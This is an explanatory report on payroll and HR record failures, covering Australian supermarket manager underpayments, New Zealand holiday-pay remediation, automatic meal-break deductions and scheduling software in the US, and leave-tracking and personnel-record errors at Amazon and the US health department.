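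In court, an employer that failed to keep a required record must disprove the allegations the record would have settled, if the claim concerns the period since September 2017. Woolworths largely avoided this because it agreed on the sampled managers' hours, except for whether one manager finished at 5.17 or 5.39 one evening. Coles had no such agreement, so it has to prove what hours its managers worked and what it paid them.

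Many employers ask salaried staff to record their time only when it differs from the usual pattern, a practice known as exceptions reporting. *Over and under, under and over* (2025), by the law firm Gadens, warns that this risks breaching the record-keeping rules. The practice also relies on busy managers to report their own overtime, which they may see no reason to do if their salary will not change.

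The judgment set no penalties or compensation, but the companies' accounts indicate the cost. Inside FMCG (2026) reported that by January 2026 Woolworths had paid salaried staff $487 million and set aside a further $786 million. The total is more than four times the top of the company's first estimate. Coles Group's *2026 Full Year Results Release* (2026) shows a $235 million charge from the ruling.

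### Misreading the law and failing to check

Employers replied that the award was too complicated. The head of the Australian Retailers Association complained that it had 994 pay rates across almost 100 pages, according to Inside Retail's *Unacceptably complex*. The headline quotes Perram, but he was describing the litigation, not the award.

The companies' defence is reasonable on set-off. Perram called the question difficult and could find no earlier case that had decided it. But the companies could have known there was a risk, because the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that makes awards, had pointed out in 2018 that a salary sufficient over a year might arguably still breach the duty to pay within each pay period.

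More careful payroll staff would also have missed this mistake, because they would have applied the company's own reading of its contracts. Woolworths Group's *Update on underpayments proceedings* (2025) estimates the effect of the set-off ruling for earlier years as well as for 2019 to 2025. During those six years, the company had already discovered its first error and was paying lawyers and accountants to review its managers' pay.

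Complexity is a much weaker excuse for never comparing salaries with hours. Even if Woolworths had been right about set-off, it would still have had to add up each manager's entitlements every 26 weeks to know whether the salary covered them. The bakery manager who works an extra hour every shift is $1,625 short after 26 weeks, with or without pooling. The basic rule was not obscure either. Woolworths explained in one sentence of its 2019 announcement that managers were entitled to their salary or to what the award gave for their actual hours, whichever was higher.

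The accounts give a rough estimate of what each kind of mistake cost. According to Food & Drink Business, Woolworths set aside $710 million following the ruling. That leaves about $560 million that it had already paid or expected to pay on its own reading of the law. The equivalent figure for Coles is $50 million, made up of the $31 million in remediation costs and the $19 million provision given in Coles Group's *Update on Federal Court of Australia Decision* (2025). These figures include more than unpaid wages, and an employer that reads the law in its own favour will admit to owing less. But at least at Woolworths, much of the bill did not depend on the disputed points of law.

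Complexity may explain more of what happened to hourly staff. Inside FMCG reports that Woolworths had also paid $191 million to fix shortfalls in their pay, even though their wages depended directly on their hours. *Should We Lose Sleep Over Wage Compliance In Australia?*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, is more optimistic and argues that employers can comply if they track hours properly.

### Who could have noticed in the supermarkets

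The managers knew they worked long hours, but their payslips showed a fixed salary, not whether it covered those hours. To find the shortfall, they would have needed their clock times and a good understanding of the award. A payroll clerk would have seen that the payment matched the contract. The software supplier had no obvious reason to question a salary its customer had entered.

An auditor who checked payments against contracts could also have missed the underpayment. The Australian Council of Trade Unions called for regular payroll audits in *Workers need more power to end wage theft* (2019), but an audit would have helped only if it started from the hours worked.

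The people who set the salaries were best placed to notice the underpayment. They had to assume some amount of overtime, and they could have checked that assumption against the company's time-clock records. Three days after the judgment, Woolworths published an estimate of what it might still owe, based on clock records. Those records had existed all along, although years of repayments and litigation had made the estimate easier to produce.

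Both companies checked too little given the risk. A comparison of salaries with hours seems to have been missing from the start, as there is no sign that either company once made it and later stopped.

### Holiday pay that depends on the last 12 months

New Zealand's problem was the calculation itself. Under the Holidays Act 2003, employees get four weeks' annual leave after a year. For each week they take, the employer must pay the greater of their ordinary weekly pay and their average weekly earnings over the previous 12 months. Other types of leave have different formulas. Because the entitlement is in weeks, the employer and employee must also agree on what "genuinely constitutes a working week" when the leave is taken.

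The two weekly figures are equal for somebody who works the same hours for the same pay every week, but they differ when hours vary. MBIE's *What's changing with employment leave?* (2026), a guide from New Zealand's employment ministry, gives the example of Niamh, a food service worker with a 24-hour contract who often picks up an extra shift and averages 30 hours a week.

Suppose she earns $30 an hour. Her contracted hours come to $720 a week, but her average earnings are $900. A payroll system that pays leave at contracted hours would give her $2,880 for four weeks of leave instead of $3,600, so she would lose $720 a year. The system would still pay her colleagues on fixed hours correctly, so a tester who checked only their pay would miss the error.

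Looking for amounts that seem wrong doesn't help much either. The ministry also describes Divya, a store manager who takes annual leave soon after 12 months of parental leave. Her holiday pay is very low but correct, because the law bases it on an average that includes the months when she earned nothing. A reviewer who investigated only surprising amounts would check Divya's payslip and could miss Niamh's, which could look normal even if it were $180 short for every week of leave.

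### Repaying the hospital staff

The largest repayment programme covers the public health service. Health New Zealand took over the payrolls of the former district health boards, which had been miscalculating holiday pay. According to Health NZ's *First Holidays Act payments to former staff made*, the programme covers around 90,000 current and 130,000 former employees on 24 payrolls, although some had been paid correctly. The review goes back to 1 May 2010.

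Sources differ on when people first knew about the problems. *Some of my friends have died waiting for this payment*, an article in the nurses' union magazine Kaitiaki, dates the first problems to 2010, while the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reports that they were identified in 2016. The Gisborne Herald puts the total owed at about $1.8 billion, and the ministry estimates over $2 billion for the health sector. Current staff in the Tairāwhiti district received an average of more than $11,000 each.

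By October 2025, 85,334 current employees on 21 of the payrolls had received at least some of their money, according to a later report by RNZ (2025). Health NZ planned to correct the last three payrolls between March and May 2026. Former staff have waited longer. The first were paid in October 2025, and Health NZ's *Holidays Act remediation payments update* (2025) reports that just over 13,000, about a tenth of those covered, had been paid by the end of that year. Former staff have to register first, so people who have moved away or never heard of the programme may miss out.

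In June 2025, nine years after RNZ says the error was discovered, Health New Zealand was still bringing Waikato's payroll into line with the law. Waikato staff received back pay up to June 2022 and had to wait for a second payment to cover the next three years.

### Who could have noticed in the hospitals

New Zealand law does not require employers to issue payslips, though employees can ask for their records. Even with a payslip, a nurse would have needed a year's earnings records and some knowledge of the Holidays Act to check a week's holiday pay. A payroll clerk could have done the calculation by hand, but a clerk who had learned the rules from the software would probably have made the same error.

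Unlike anyone inside a hospital, a software supplier could test a formula once and correct it for every customer. But no supplier could program the whole Act. Software can compare two averages, but the length of Niamh's working week depends on an agreement between her and her employer. If they never discussed it, somebody had to choose a default for the software to use.

An auditor would have had to check each district's payroll against the Act. Comparing districts with each other would have been a poor test, because all 24 ended up in the repayment programme.

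That pattern makes the complexity defence stronger in New Zealand than in Australia. Two dozen payroll offices are unlikely to have become careless in the same way at the same time, so a shared difficulty with the law or the software is a better explanation. Kaitiaki also lists the police, the blood service, the food company Heinz-Watties and the ministry responsible for employment law among the employers affected.

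But a complicated law is also a reason to check more, because it makes errors in payroll rules more likely, even though it also makes them harder for reviewers to recognise. Employers that found the Act too hard to apply had little reason to assume that their payroll systems were applying it correctly.

### The law that replaces the Holidays Act

Parliament has replaced the Act with the Employment Leave Act, which received royal assent on 6 August 2026 and takes effect on 6 August 2028. Employers must follow the old rules until then, and state schools may stay on them for up to ten years after royal assent. Employers remain liable for past underpayments.

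Under the new law, employees earn 0.0769 hours of annual leave for each standard hour, which is an hour their employment agreement requires them to work. One hourly rate applies to every type of leave. For additional hours, which employees can refuse, the employer immediately pays an extra 12.5 per cent of the ordinary rate instead of providing annual and sick leave. Niamh would get an extra $22.50 a week for her six additional hours, and nobody would need to look up her last 12 months of earnings. Employers will also have to provide a pay statement for every pay period.

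The simpler rules leave some employees worse off. The opposition Labour Party puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to Waatea News' *New Leave Law Passes as Government Hails Reform* (2026). The ministry's own examples include a sales consultant whose leave pay falls because it no longer reflects commission, and a part-time shop assistant who will earn sick leave in proportion to her hours instead of the full ten days.

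The new calculation still depends on whether an hour is standard or additional, and that can change without anyone editing a contract. If Niamh and her employer start to treat the extra shift as a regular commitment, those hours may become standard hours, and she would earn leave on them. Software that relied on her written agreement would keep paying the 12.5 per cent. The ministry advises employers to make sure agreements reflect the hours people actually work, so someone will still have to compare the agreements with those hours.

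## Working time and shifts: automatic break deductions and managers who change the software's schedule

Some American employers set their timekeeping software to subtract a meal break from every shift, whether or not the employee stopped working. Anyone who worked through lunch has to report it to be paid for that time. In Australia's supermarkets, nobody compared the managers' salaries with the hours they worked. Where breaks are deducted automatically, employees are supposed to compare their own pay with their hours every day, but they cannot see the software's settings and usually cannot change the result.

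Scheduling software gives its reviewer more power, because a store manager can see and change the proposed shifts before anyone works them. The changes may still make the schedule worse, because the software sometimes predicts customer numbers more accurately than the manager does.

### Half an hour at a time

Suppose a company has 200 hourly employees who earn $20 an hour. Each works five shifts of eight and a half hours a week. The software subtracts half an hour from every shift, which leaves 40 paid hours and a weekly wage of $800. Once a week, each employee works through lunch and does not report it.

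Half an hour at $20 an hour is $10. Together the employees lose $2,000 a week, or $104,000 over 52 weeks. An exception report that flags pay changes of more than 10 per cent will list none of these employees, because $10 is 1.25 per cent of the weekly wage. A lower threshold would not help, since the software pays everybody the same $800 every week, so their pay never changes.

For these employees, $104,000 is too low. The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), the main federal law on pay and hours, requires time and a half after 40 hours in a week. They are already paid for 40 hours, so the unpaid half-hour is overtime. The company therefore owes $15 for each missed break, or $156,000 a year. The lower figure would be right for part-time staff.

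If reporting a missed break takes an employee five minutes of unpaid time, it costs about $1.67 for a chance of recovering $10, so the report is worth making if payroll corrects at least one in six. But the employee may also worry about annoying the supervisor who sets next week's shifts, and a one-in-fifty chance of losing $500 worth of shifts is enough to offset the whole $10. An employer that receives few reports therefore cannot tell whether staff are taking their breaks or have stopped reporting missed ones.

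Any default favours one side when people forget to override it. If the company paid for every meal break unless employees clocked out, it would overpay everyone who forgot, but it would have a good reason to look for the mistake and the records to find it. With automatic deductions, an employee who is $10 short sees only their own payslip and has no way of knowing that 199 others have the same problem.

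### What timekeeping programs let supervisors do

Tippett, Alexander and Eigen (2017), in *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance*, examined 13 timekeeping programs. They relied on the makers' websites and on demonstration and training videos, and did not install the programs. Their study can therefore show what the software could do at the time, but not which settings employers chose or how much pay anyone lost.

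One tutorial showed how to set up a break rule for an employee scheduled from eight to five, Monday to Friday. The schedule covered 45 hours, and the software recorded 40 after deducting breaks. To reverse a deduction, the employee may have to ask a supervisor to change the timesheet, or write in a paper log that somebody later types into the system. If the employee or supervisor forgets, the employer keeps the money. The timecard may not show the deduction as a change.

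The program in that tutorial could also add a break when an employee had not clocked out for one. The added break will sometimes be correct, since people do forget to clock out for lunch, but an employee who had no time for lunch would leave the same record.

Software makers present automatic break deductions as a way to save time. Tippett and colleagues reject this explanation because employees could record their real breaks with a phone, a badge or the log-in to their call-centre software. Better records were available, as they say, but they did not interview employers, so their evidence does not show why employers preferred the deduction. A hospital, for example, might use it because it reasonably expects busy nurses to forget to clock out.

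Supervisors are unlikely to catch the error by reviewing the exceptions the software flags. The programs were advertised as a way of "managing by exception", which works like an exception report in payroll. Some of the flags marked early arrivals, late departures and overtime, all of which cost the employer money. But if employees don't clock out for lunch, working through it creates no unusual entry to flag, so a supervisor could check every exception carefully and still miss the unpaid work.

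In one training video, supervisors could approve all, some or none of an employee's overtime, with "all" selected by default. The other two options are misleading because an employer must pay for overtime even if the employee worked it without permission, though it can discipline the employee. Tippett and colleagues expected supervisors to be drawn to "some" because people tend to pick the middle of three options. They based this prediction on research into consumer choice and did not test it on supervisors.

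In programs that follow the Defense Department's audit guidelines for contractors, a supervisor can accept or reject a time entry, but only the employee can change it. Tippett and colleagues expected this design to reduce cheating, since a supervisor who wanted to remove an hour would have to ask the employee to do it. The audit manual also advises against letting supervisors edit timecards if they are responsible for meeting a budget. The Labor Department's record-keeping rules, written in the 1980s for paper records, contain little about edits by supervisors.

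### What the courts make of an employee's silence

American law generally allows employers to deduct meal breaks automatically if staff have a way to report the ones they miss. Courts have reached different results when staff did not use it.

In *White v. Baptist Mem'l Health Care Corp* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a nurse, Margaret White. According to Justia's summary of *White v. Baptist* (2012), she said that the hospital group paid her when her whole unit missed a break, but sometimes did not when she alone missed one. She eventually stopped using the log for reporting missed breaks. She knew how to get payroll errors corrected but thought it would be "an uphill battle". The court held that an employer with a reasonable reporting process is not liable for unpaid time if the employee fails to follow that process, according to the law firm Seyfarth's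 *Plug Pulled On Another Automatic Meal Period Deduction Case* (2012). One of the three judges dissented.

Thirteen years later, a different appeals court was less willing to accept employees' silence about missed breaks as a defence. The Labor Department had sued Levering, a Missouri nursing home operator that deducted 30 minutes for meals, alleging that it knew or should have known that staff routinely worked through them (Eighth Circuit, 2025). Levering replied that the staff had not used its process for reporting missed breaks. The trial court ruled for Levering, but the appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one (Parker Poe, 2025). Levering and its management company later agreed to pay $380,000 (Bloomberg Law, *DOL, Nursing Home Operator Reach Deal to End Fair Wages Case*, 2025).

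The Eighth Circuit's approach better fits how these errors happen. A supervisor who sees an aide feeding residents during a lunch break knows the aide is working, whether or not the aide files a form. If the missing form settles the matter, the employer has little reason to act on what its supervisors can see.

Employees who prove their case may still not recover everything. In June 2026 a third appeals court ruled on a claim the Labor Department had brought for nearly 6,000 employees of Comprehensive Healthcare, which ran nursing and assisted-living homes in Pennsylvania. The trial court had awarded almost $36 million, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Bloomberg Law (2026) reported that the appeals court upheld findings that the company had kept inaccurate records, paid people for scheduled rather than actual hours and failed to pay for work during meals. But it rejected the part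 of the award for "overtime gap time", meaning unpaid hours below 40 in a week when the employee also worked overtime.

An employee whose timecard shows 39 hours but who also worked through five half-hour lunches has worked 41.5 hours. The last hour and a half is overtime, which the employee can claim under the FLSA. The hour between 39 and 40 is gap time, which the employee cannot recover through the FLSA under this ruling, although state law may provide a remedy. Other federal courts have taken a different view of gap time.

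Part-time staff can have even less protection under federal law. Tippett and colleagues explain that an unpaid break breaches the FLSA if the extra time would have counted as overtime, or if it brings average pay below the minimum wage. Someone who works 30.5 hours and is paid $600 for 30 of them still averages $19.67 an hour, far above the federal minimum of $7.25. If the 200 employees were all part-time, they would probably have to rely on state law to recover their $104,000.

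It can also be unclear what counts as a break. A security guard at a Tennessee children's hospital had to listen to his radio during lunch and respond if something happened. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the Sixth Circuit held in March 2026 that this was not enough to make the time paid work. An automatic 30-minute deduction is the same whether a guard only might have to respond or spends the whole break responding.

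Small losses, such as the $520 a year each part-timer at the invented company would lose, are hard to pursue in individual lawsuits. More than 3,700 people joined a federal collective action against Mercy Health, a hospital group that deducted meal breaks automatically. In an *Order Granting Decertification* (2026), the court broke up the collective action and dismissed the employees who had joined it.

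### Guidance the Labor Department withdrew

In April 2024 the Department of Labor explained to its field staff, in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (2024), how existing law applied to this kind of software. In one example, an employee who usually takes a 30-minute unpaid lunch skips it on a busy day. If the software deducts the break anyway because of the employee's past entries, and nobody checks, the employer may fail to pay for all the hours worked.

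The guidance also covered newer programs that fill in timesheets with predictions based on earlier entries, scheduled shifts and business rules. Employers remain responsible for the accuracy of these "smart" entries. Prediction can make the original problem worse, because past timesheets may record breaks that nobody took. A program trained on them would predict more such breaks, and its timesheets would look normal.

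The Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins* page lists the guidance as withdrawn because it was issued under an executive order of President Biden's that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), an alert from the law firm Cooley, reported in February that the document had disappeared from the department's website, and reminded employers that the FLSA still applied when they used AI to track or monitor staff. The duty to pay for all hours worked never depended on the guidance, and the department reached its settlement with Levering eight months after the revocation.

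Time between tasks can go unrecorded in a similar way. The 2024 document described hotel software that assigns rooms to housekeepers as guests check out and rearranges the work during the day. A housekeeper who has to stay nearby until the next room is assigned is generally working while she waits. If the hotel counts only the minutes she spends cleaning, it will underpay her, and the amount of unpaid time will depend on how well the software planned her day.

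### From a sales forecast to a list of shifts

In *AI in human resource management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Berg and Johnston (2025) call scheduling perhaps the oldest use of algorithms in HR. It goes back to a 1950s method for planning large projects. The aim is still to make the best use of people and equipment within limits, such as a shop's wage budget.

A supermarket's software might predict 1,200 customers between ten and two on Saturday, or 300 an hour. If a cashier can serve 30 an hour, the store needs ten cashiers. The software then looks for shifts that fill those ten places without breaking any of the limits.

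A manager can intervene before or after the software creates the shifts. *Labor Demand Forecasting*, a manual from the HR software company Workday, describes changes made before. Users can multiply a forecast to allow for a season or an event, set labour budgets by day or week, and override the usual opening hours. They then click a button that turns the forecast into staffing plans and can overwrite the earlier labour demand.

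Changing the forecast affects every shift that depends on it, while swapping two cashiers affects only those two people. The changes can also duplicate each other. If the manager raises Saturday's forecast by 20 per cent because of a football match, the software will schedule 12 cashiers. A deputy who knows about the match but not the new forecast might then add two more, although the 12 already allow for the extra customers.

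### When changing the schedule helps

*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) examines a grocery chain's scheduling algorithm using evidence from real stores. The number of changes managers make to a schedule is a poor guide to whether those changes help.

Two extra cashiers for four hours cost the invented supermarket $160 at $20 an hour. Suppose that if a crowd comes, they save the store $400 in profit from customers who would otherwise have left. Adding them is worthwhile if the chance of a crowd is above 40 per cent.

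| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Times the manager added two cashiers | 50 | 50 |
| Times the crowd came | 30 | 15 |
| Profit saved | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Extra wages | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Result | +$4,000 | −$2,000 |

The two managers overrode the software equally often, but the store would have done better if Manager B had left the schedule alone. Collins made a similar point about recruiters who overruled a tool that was more accurate than they were. An employer that set a minimum number of overrides, to prove that its managers were paying attention, would encourage more overrides like Manager B's.

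Managers are most likely to improve the schedule when they know something the software does not, such as that a football match is coming up. Berg and Johnston note that even systems that adjust to outside events cannot predict everything. On an ordinary Tuesday, a manager may have only a hunch to add to a schedule based on sales from hundreds of other Tuesdays.

Managers also have their own reasons to change a schedule. A manager whose bonus depends on the wage bill may remove a cashier the store needs, and one who worries about complaints over queues may add a cashier every weekend. Either could say the change was based on local knowledge.

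When managers change a forecast, an employer can check whether the changes help by keeping the software's original figure and comparing both forecasts with what happened. If the software predicted 1,200 customers, the manager changed that to 1,440 and 1,380 came, the software was out by 180 and the manager by 60. After a few dozen changes, the employer would have some idea whose forecasts were more accurate. Simply comparing days when managers intervened with days when they didn't is less reliable, because managers tend to step in when they expect something unusual, so those days would have been different anyway.

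Even this comparison is imperfect, because staffing affects how many customers stay. Changes to shifts are even harder to judge, because a store that uses 12 cashiers can't observe what would have happened with ten. A fairer test would be to put a random selection of the managers' less important changes into effect and compare sales, queues and wages with and without them.

Automatic break deductions can also distort staffing figures. The 200 employees in the earlier example each worked an unrecorded half-hour a week, so the records show 8,000 hours when the work took 8,100. The missing 100 hours equal the work of two and a half full-time people. According to Berg and Johnston, the most basic scheduling systems in service industries largely base their predictions on past staffing needs. If such a system uses recorded hours to measure those needs, it will schedule 8,000 hours again, and the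 shortage that made people miss lunch will continue.

### Letting technicians choose their jobs

Berg and Johnston assess HR software by asking what the employer wants it to achieve, what data it uses and how its makers programmed it. They are sceptical about much of what vendors sell, particularly tools meant to measure a person's character or performance. They accept that hours of work are easier to count. But a scheduling system only has data on things that leave a digital trace, and workers may know about problems that don't.

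One of their examples is BT Group, the British telecommunications company, whose field technicians repair and maintain equipment. Managers used to assign the jobs. BT then built a system that gave qualified technicians a list of recommended jobs and let them choose what to do and where. The system allocated tasks rather than shifts, so it is only partly comparable with a store's rota.

BT developed the system in-house with the technicians' help and prioritised making its recommendations understandable. Managers and technicians accepted that the person on the job needed freedom to deal with problems the programmers had not anticipated. A technician who knew that a job was likely to overrun could take that into account when choosing, whereas a cashier who thinks a published shift is understaffed has to persuade somebody to change it.

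The company still set limits, since the list contained only jobs that fitted its productivity targets. BT's experience shows that an employer can give workers a real choice within an automated system, but Berg and Johnston give no figures on how often technicians passed over the top recommendation, or on whether repairs became faster or better.

Berg and Johnston's other example is an algorithm and job portal that Massachusetts used during the Covid-19 pandemic to match nursing staff with short-staffed care homes. The algorithm took into account how urgent each vacancy was, where the homes were, and when and where staff could work. The system increased the number of staff per resident and the hours worked per day. The people who ran the project credited close cooperation between the nursing homes, policymakers and developers, but Berg and Johnston point out that this explanation left out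 the nurses.

Berg and Johnston want HR managers to help design and oversee the systems they use, and workers to take part when software affects their schedules. They acknowledge that this slows development and would require HR staff to learn much more about AI. Consultation on a meal-break rule could be fairly short. A few nurses could tell the employer on which wards staff never get an uninterrupted half-hour, and why nobody there fills in the form.

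## Leave and personnel records: Amazon and the US health department

Some Amazon workers lost their jobs because the company approved their leave in one computer system but recorded the same days as unexplained absence in another, according to a New York Times investigation published in October 2021. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also had unreliable personnel records when it dismissed about 10,000 people in April 2025. A lawsuit alleges that officials went ahead with the dismissals knowing the records were unreliable.

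### How approved leave becomes a no-show

In an invented example, a warehouse worker gets two weeks' leave for an operation. The leave system stores the dates. When the worker doesn't swipe a badge on Monday, the attendance system records a no-show unless the leave system has sent it a code for that day. After three no-shows, it flags the worker for abandoning the job, and HR ends the worker's pay and benefits.

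The attendance record correctly shows that the worker was absent. A supervisor who checks it against the badge data will confirm the absence, but only someone who also opens the leave system will see that the leave was approved. If the software held every absence for review while a leave case was open, a missing code would delay some justified dismissals but would not cause anyone on leave to lose their job.

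Karen Weise, one of the Times reporters, told the radio programme Marketplace that two of Amazon's systems did not exchange data, so the company flagged people on approved leave as having abandoned their jobs (Brancaccio, Conlon and Garretson, 2021, *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs*). According to The Week's *Amazon concedes its paid and unpaid leave system is 'deficient'*, Amazon had taken over leave administration from contractors it had outgrown, and its own administrators had warned of systems "prone to delay and error".

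### The $90 that led to 179 sites

A separate fault affected pay. Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma, was still in hospital after having a baby when she saw that her payslip showed $450 instead of $540. She reported the error, but Amazon did not fix it quickly, and she eventually emailed its founder, Jeff Bezos. The investigation that followed found that the fault had gone undetected for about a year and a half and had affected as many as 179 Amazon sites.

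Jones was missing a sixth of her pay. Pay often changes when somebody goes on leave, so an exception report that flagged a change of this size would also have listed many correct payslips. To find the error, a payroll officer would have had to calculate what each person on leave should receive.

In an interview with the Times's reporters, Amazon largely accepted their findings and said it was still auditing the problem and repaying people. It scheduled a fix to the two unconnected systems for March 2022, as part of a three-year plan. But in a statement to Marketplace, it denied that the problems were widespread and ongoing. It said new controls over the previous 18 months had left "less than 1 percent" of people with a problem while on paid leave.

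That figure leaves out unpaid leave, and the statement did not explain how Amazon had counted. If Amazon counted only the problems it knew about, the fault Jones reported would not have been included until someone investigated it. Even a low rate can affect many people at a company this size. If 100,000 employees took paid leave in a year, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean nearly 1,000 people were affected.

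As Amazon said, the pandemic made matters worse. Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Heavily Automated, Frugal HR Leaves Sick Workers in Limbo* (2020) describes workers who said the company owed them back pay or had scheduled them for shifts while they were ill. They repeatedly failed to get help through chatbots, apps and phone menus. The article is based on six workers' accounts, so it shows what correcting an error could involve but not how often workers had these problems.

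### A dismissal by automated email

Later lawsuits make similar allegations. In *Coddens v. Amazon*, filed in July 2026, a former process assistant manager says that Amazon approved his leave under the federal Family and Medical Leave Act to care for his seriously ill wife, then dismissed him for being absent. The Act protects such absences. The table is based on the accounts in New England Biz Law Update's *Employee says FMLA leave-tracking errors led to termination* (2026) and in HR Dive.

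| Chance to catch the error | What the employee alleges |
|---|---|
| Leave approval, February 2026 | Amazon approved the leave, including absences since November, but corrected only some of the dates |
| Attendance balance | The balance fell below zero because it still included protected absences |
| HR and management | He contacted them repeatedly, and an HR representative told him Amazon could not dismiss him while his leave case was open |
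| Dismissal | Amazon dismissed him in an automated email that cited the negative balance |
| Appeal | The manager relied on a phone call with him and did not examine his documents |
| After the appeal | Amazon did not send the explanation it had promised, and told him he could apply for a lower-level job after three months |

Amazon did not immediately respond to HR Dive's request for comment, and no court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, at least one person in HR knew the dismissal should not happen, but the email still went out. The appeal could have corrected the mistake if the manager had compared the absences with the approved leave. A phone call could show little more than that the employee disagreed with the balance.

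Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Employee Settle Bias Class Action Over Attendance Policy* (2026) reports a settlement with a worker who said he had lost his job over attendance points after medical leave. But according to Exlitem, which reports on trials, a jury found for Amazon against a woman the company had dismissed for "job abandonment" while she was trying to extend her approved leave. These lawsuits do not show how common such errors are, because a company with more than a million employees would face some claims even if its records were very good. They also do not show whether the fix planned for March 2022 worked.

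### When the software follows the policy

Employers can penalise protected absences even when no data is lost between systems. Amazon gives hourly workers a bank of unpaid time off and deducts from it when they miss work without approved leave. The legal advocacy group Better Balance helped file a *Class Action Complaint* (2025) for Cayla Lyster, a New York warehouse worker. The complaint alleges that Amazon also deducts hours while workers wait for a decision on a disability request. When the bank falls below zero, a central system emails workers that they have 48 hours to explain the absences or risk dismissal.

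Under such a rule, the employer's delay uses up the worker's hours. Someone with 20 hours banked and ten-hour shifts would have a negative balance on the third day of waiting. Lyster, who has a connective-tissue disorder and had asked for a chair and work without ladders, says she once waited almost six weeks. During an earlier wait, she drove 45 minutes to the warehouse, swiped her badge, and drove home without pay. The swipe prevented the deduction, even though she had done no work.

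Amazon says it refunds the hours once it approves a request, but the complaint alleges that it often fails to do so. In May 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, found reasonable cause to believe that Amazon had violated Lyster's rights and that its emails had a chilling effect. Amazon disputes the lawsuit, and a spokesperson says in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Attendance Policy Punishes Disability, Lawsuit Says* (2025) that a dedicated team reviews each request individually. The team could have reviewed the request for a chair even if nobody reviewed the deductions made while it was pending.

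New Jersey sued over similar practices after its civil rights division examined a random sample of more than 27,000 requests that Amazon's warehouse staff had made in two years. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that the company scattered the information on each request across several databases, where it often appeared incomplete. One pregnant employee complained to Amazon's ethics hotline that the company had put her on leave while it considered her request for a wheelchair. The hotline found no violation of Amazon's policies, but an investigation that checks only whether staff followed a policy will miss faults in the policy itself. Lyster says her own ethics complaint also ended with a finding of no violation.

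Stempel (2025) reports in *Amazon Sued Over 'Punitive' Handling of Employee Absences* that Amazon denied New Jersey's claims and said it approves more than 99 per cent of pregnancy-related requests. The approval rate does not show how long people waited or whether they lost pay while waiting.

### Wrong ratings at the health department

HHS announced its job cuts on 27 March 2025 and sent the notices on 1 April. Many employees learned by email that their leave began immediately and their jobs would end on 2 June. Seven of them sued. All seven say their notices listed lower performance ratings than they had received, and five say the notices gave a wrong or incomplete "competitive area", the part of the agency within which employees compete to keep their jobs. The January 2026 opinion in *Jackson v. Kennedy*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out these allegations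 and the government's reply.

Performance is one of four factors that US agencies use to rank employees in a mass dismissal. If an office keeps seven of its ten people and a wrong rating moves someone from sixth place to eighth, that person loses their job and the colleague who was eighth stays. The plaintiffs also allege that low ratings made whole offices look weak and more likely to be targeted.

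HHS says that ratings "were not a factor" in these dismissals. If it chose which offices to cut without regard to ratings, correct records would not have saved the plaintiffs' jobs. The plaintiffs point to a memorandum from the White House budget office and the personnel office that told agencies to prioritise removing underperforming staff. The memorandum makes it plausible that HHS used the ratings but does not prove it. Nobody has yet established which account is right.

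The plaintiffs allege that officials, including staff of the cost-cutting unit DOGE, collected personnel data from several sources, matched the records and searched them for people to dismiss. The court's opinion does not describe an automated decision. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that Elon Musk had helped identify waste but that "it was up to me to make the decision". An HHS spokesperson blamed the errors on inaccurate data from the department's "multiple, siloed HR divisions", according to BioSpace's *Fired HHS Staff Sue RFK Jr., Musk*.

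There is no sign that a run of correct results had led anyone to trust the records, so this was not automation complacency either. HHS delayed the notices for a few days, reportedly partly because of doubts about the data, and officials spent a weekend checking. Two days after the notices went out, Kennedy said 20 per cent of the cuts would have to be reversed "because we'll make mistakes". A week later, according to the lawsuit, he said that slowing down to fix mistakes "takes too long and you lose political momentum". The government's lawyers argue that his remarks about mistakes concerned whole divisions, not personnel records.

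At ten minutes a notice, about 104 people could have done a basic check of 10,000 notices in two working days, or about 1,670 hours in total. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $8.33 a notice. The Privacy Act, under which the employees are suing, guarantees at least $1,000 to anyone who wins. Leaving aside the employees' own losses, checks that caught 80 per cent of errors would pay for themselves if at least about one notice in a hundred contained an error that would otherwise lead to a successful claim.

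Checkers need a reliable record to compare with the notice, but HHS's records were in poor order. The employees knew their own ratings, though, and could have corrected the records if HHS had asked first. Congress required something similar in 1988, after an inquiry into agencies that cut people's benefits because of unverified computer matches. Before acting against someone because of a computer match, an agency must verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it. The plaintiffs say the agencies broke this rule, and will have to prove that it applied.

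Judge Beryl Howell allowed the claims against the agencies to proceed but dismissed those against individual officials. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true. Two plaintiffs and one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, left the case in March 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Jackson v. Kennedy*, the five remaining plaintiffs have until 12 March 2027 to finish gathering evidence and ask to represent a wider class. Final motions are not due until September 2027, more than two years after the firings.

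One plaintiff, aged 68, says she lost a lifelong pension because HHS dismissed her just short of five years' service. Even if no one lost a job because of the ratings, wrong personnel data can affect severance pay, temporary health cover and later applications, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

### Why complaints are a weak alarm

Kennedy's plan to reinstate people afterwards required somebody to find out which dismissals were mistakes. None of the seven plaintiffs appeared to have got their jobs back by the January ruling.

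People on leave are often ill or caring for someone who is, and a dismissed employee usually loses access to the staff app and work email. HR staff at several Amazon warehouses told the Times that they could try to reinstate workers who came back to them. But Jodi Kantor, Weise's co-reporter, told Brancaccio and colleagues that "very often these people just disappear". Many of the HR staff also felt unable to do anything about the cause.

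Complaints can therefore be misleading about which errors are most common. Suppose an employer underpays 100 people and wrongly dismisses another 100. If 30 of the underpaid complain but only five of the dismissed do, underpayment will look six times as common as wrongful dismissal. Errors in an employee's favour are even less likely to prompt complaints. An employee who kept a job because a colleague was given the wrong rating probably does not know it, and has no reason to ask.

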